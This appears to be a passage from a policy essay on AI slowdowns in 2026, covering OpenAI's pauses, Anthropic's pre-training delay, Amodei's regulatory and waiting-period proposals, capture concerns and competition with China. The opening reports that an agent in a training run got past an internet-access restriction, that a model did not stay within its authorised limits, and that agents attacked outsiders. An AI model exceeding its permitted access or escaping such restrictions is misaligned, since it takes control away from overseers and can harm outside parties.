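*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the August pause and reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The wider September pause came after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to OpenAI's flagship model, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

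These decisions were expensive in a close race, but most of them followed OpenAI's own failures. Stopping may have been the cheaper choice, because a company whose agents have attacked outsiders risks lawsuits and lost customers if it carries on as before.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is more unusual, because Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first long stage of building a model, so Anthropic had no finished product to withhold, although some reporters wrote of a delayed release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of some new models until it got better at detecting misuse. It used the pre-training delay to strengthen its defences against theft of the model and improve the model's alignment, meaning how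 well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That seems fair, since a company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. But Anthropic had released two models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell in the meantime.

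Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent on the news when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Other reports that day gave figures between 5 and 9 per cent. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, gives two good reasons to doubt that investors were rewarding the delay, which would have been a striking exception to premise 2. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, so the market should have allowed for it. The index company MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise suggests only that investors didn't consider six weeks a serious loss.

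The same critic thinks the announcement was self-serving. Before the listing, Anthropic described the delay as a risk to investors, and afterwards Amodei presented it as leadership on safety. Nobody outside the company can check the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. The critic accepts that the date probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates, but they are there at the company's invitation.

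### Amodei's proposals

Amodei published three essays on regulation in 2026, and each asked for control at an earlier stage of development than the last. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating powerful models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, the danger that people would lose control of it, and its ability to automate AI research, which could make the other dangers grow faster. The government could block or reverse a release. Either an agency or authorised private organisations could do the testing. The private version would need to avoid the problem with the 737 MAX, where the people checking the aircraft worked for its manufacturer.

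He said he hadn't asked for this before because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, hoping that better evidence would lead to better rules. This was a deliberate response to the Collingridge dilemma, which he cited. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear, and feared that even the governments that had begun to act were at least a year behind.

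The September essay first proposed that each developer give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could examine training as well as finished models, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The second step was for companies and governments in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

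Amodei thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He had opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. His change of mind is consistent with the economics of waiting, in which delay has value only if somebody learns from it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the proposals to training and internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could stop them. This would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed. Testing and embedded evaluators would become mandatory. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without a matching improvement in safety.

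The remaining proposal deals with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Anthropic already does this to a limited extent. METR reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement, and that no company should let them. He wants a law requiring a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can help develop later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself, with exemptions for safety and security work.

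### How much time a waiting period buys

Some critics thought two weeks was absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says Amodei has offered to slow from 90 to about 85 kilometres an hour.

A wait costs a company less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let the company do research $m$ times as fast. During a wait of $w$ days, it gets through what would have taken $w/m$ days with the new model, so it loses

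$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

days. If the new model speeds up research by 25 per cent, a 14-day wait sets the company back by about 3 days, and a 90-day wait by 18. If it doubles the speed, the losses are 7 and 45 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a much more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If developers applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, the median forecast date for fully automated AI research would be about two months later, and the date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would be three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,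 because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and they depend on the group's view that AI will soon dramatically speed up its own development. They also measure only delay, and two weeks spent examining a model before relying on it could prevent a mistake even if it barely delayed AI development. But by these estimates, even the longer waiting period would add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

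That is partly why Lifland favours limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Amodei is open to such limits but prefers to make permission depend on safety, since this would give companies a reason to make their models safer. His approach needs reliable safety tests. Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is still so poor that officials will have to make disputed judgements, although he would trust officials more than the companies.

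### Who would gain from the rules

Some opponents think that Anthropic wants regulation to keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulation aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and exclude newcomers. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire made a similar accusation. In September, Trump said the opposite, that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

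Some evidence supports the accusation. Two large developers helped write state laws that now serve as models for a federal one, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from limits on its Chinese rivals. But the details of Amodei's proposals don't fit the accusation very well. A waiting period most disadvantages the company with the best model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules, and states to be free to go further than federal law. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. The revenue threshold in the June draft would also exempt most new companies, at least until they grew.

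A selfish motive wouldn't make the rules bad, either. DuPont expected to profit from a ban on CFCs, and the ban was still worth having. Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. He points out that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says very little about controlling officials who could shut a company down. Amodei does ask for a well-defined procedure and safeguards against political favouritism, but a procedure that works in an emergency and can't be abused would be difficult to write.

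### Whether restraint can last without law

Amodei agrees with his critics that voluntary commitments are not enough, because one company that breaks them can endanger everybody. In the meantime he relies on what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when new employees tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front of AI development for this to work well, which encourages other companies to compete on capability as well as on responsible practices.

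The record of 2026 supports a modest version of Amodei's claim. Companies accepted delays of weeks or months that no law required, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But each company chose its own conditions for resuming, and its rivals didn't stop. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models after calling for a slower pace, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. No known case of voluntary restraint has yet lasted long enough to make a leading company lose its place.

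Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. "Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would remove the temptation for American companies to overtake a rival that had slowed down, though it wouldn't bind companies in China.

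### Slowing down with China close behind

Amodei rejects a complete pause because he, like the Speaker, worries that slowing down would hand the lead to China. He wants to stop exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese developers' remote access to data centres, and make American models harder to steal or copy. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful.

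How much time they have now depends on the size of the lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of it. The Speaker's argument is therefore fairly weak against a few weeks of compulsory testing before release. It is much stronger against the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety research needs, which American companies couldn't take alone without falling behind. For that, either export controls would have to lengthen the lead or Chinese developers would have to slow down as well. (They might slow down a little anyway if they depend on copying American models, as Kornbluh's report of tens of thousands of fake accounts suggests some do.)

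Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China essential. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan depends on China responding to the pause by negotiating, but China could use the time to catch up instead. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also argues that cooperation among democracies is not enough, and proposes a United Nations process to work out how countries could check on one another.

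Fear of falling behind affects regulators as well as companies. In September, members of the European Commission were considering whether stricter rules would cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't adopt them too.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington that month. The White House then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. But the two leaders did not agree on safety protocols, and Trump told the United Nations that he would reject any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The channel could help the two governments deal with an accident, but it gives neither a way to check whether developers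 in the other country have slowed down.
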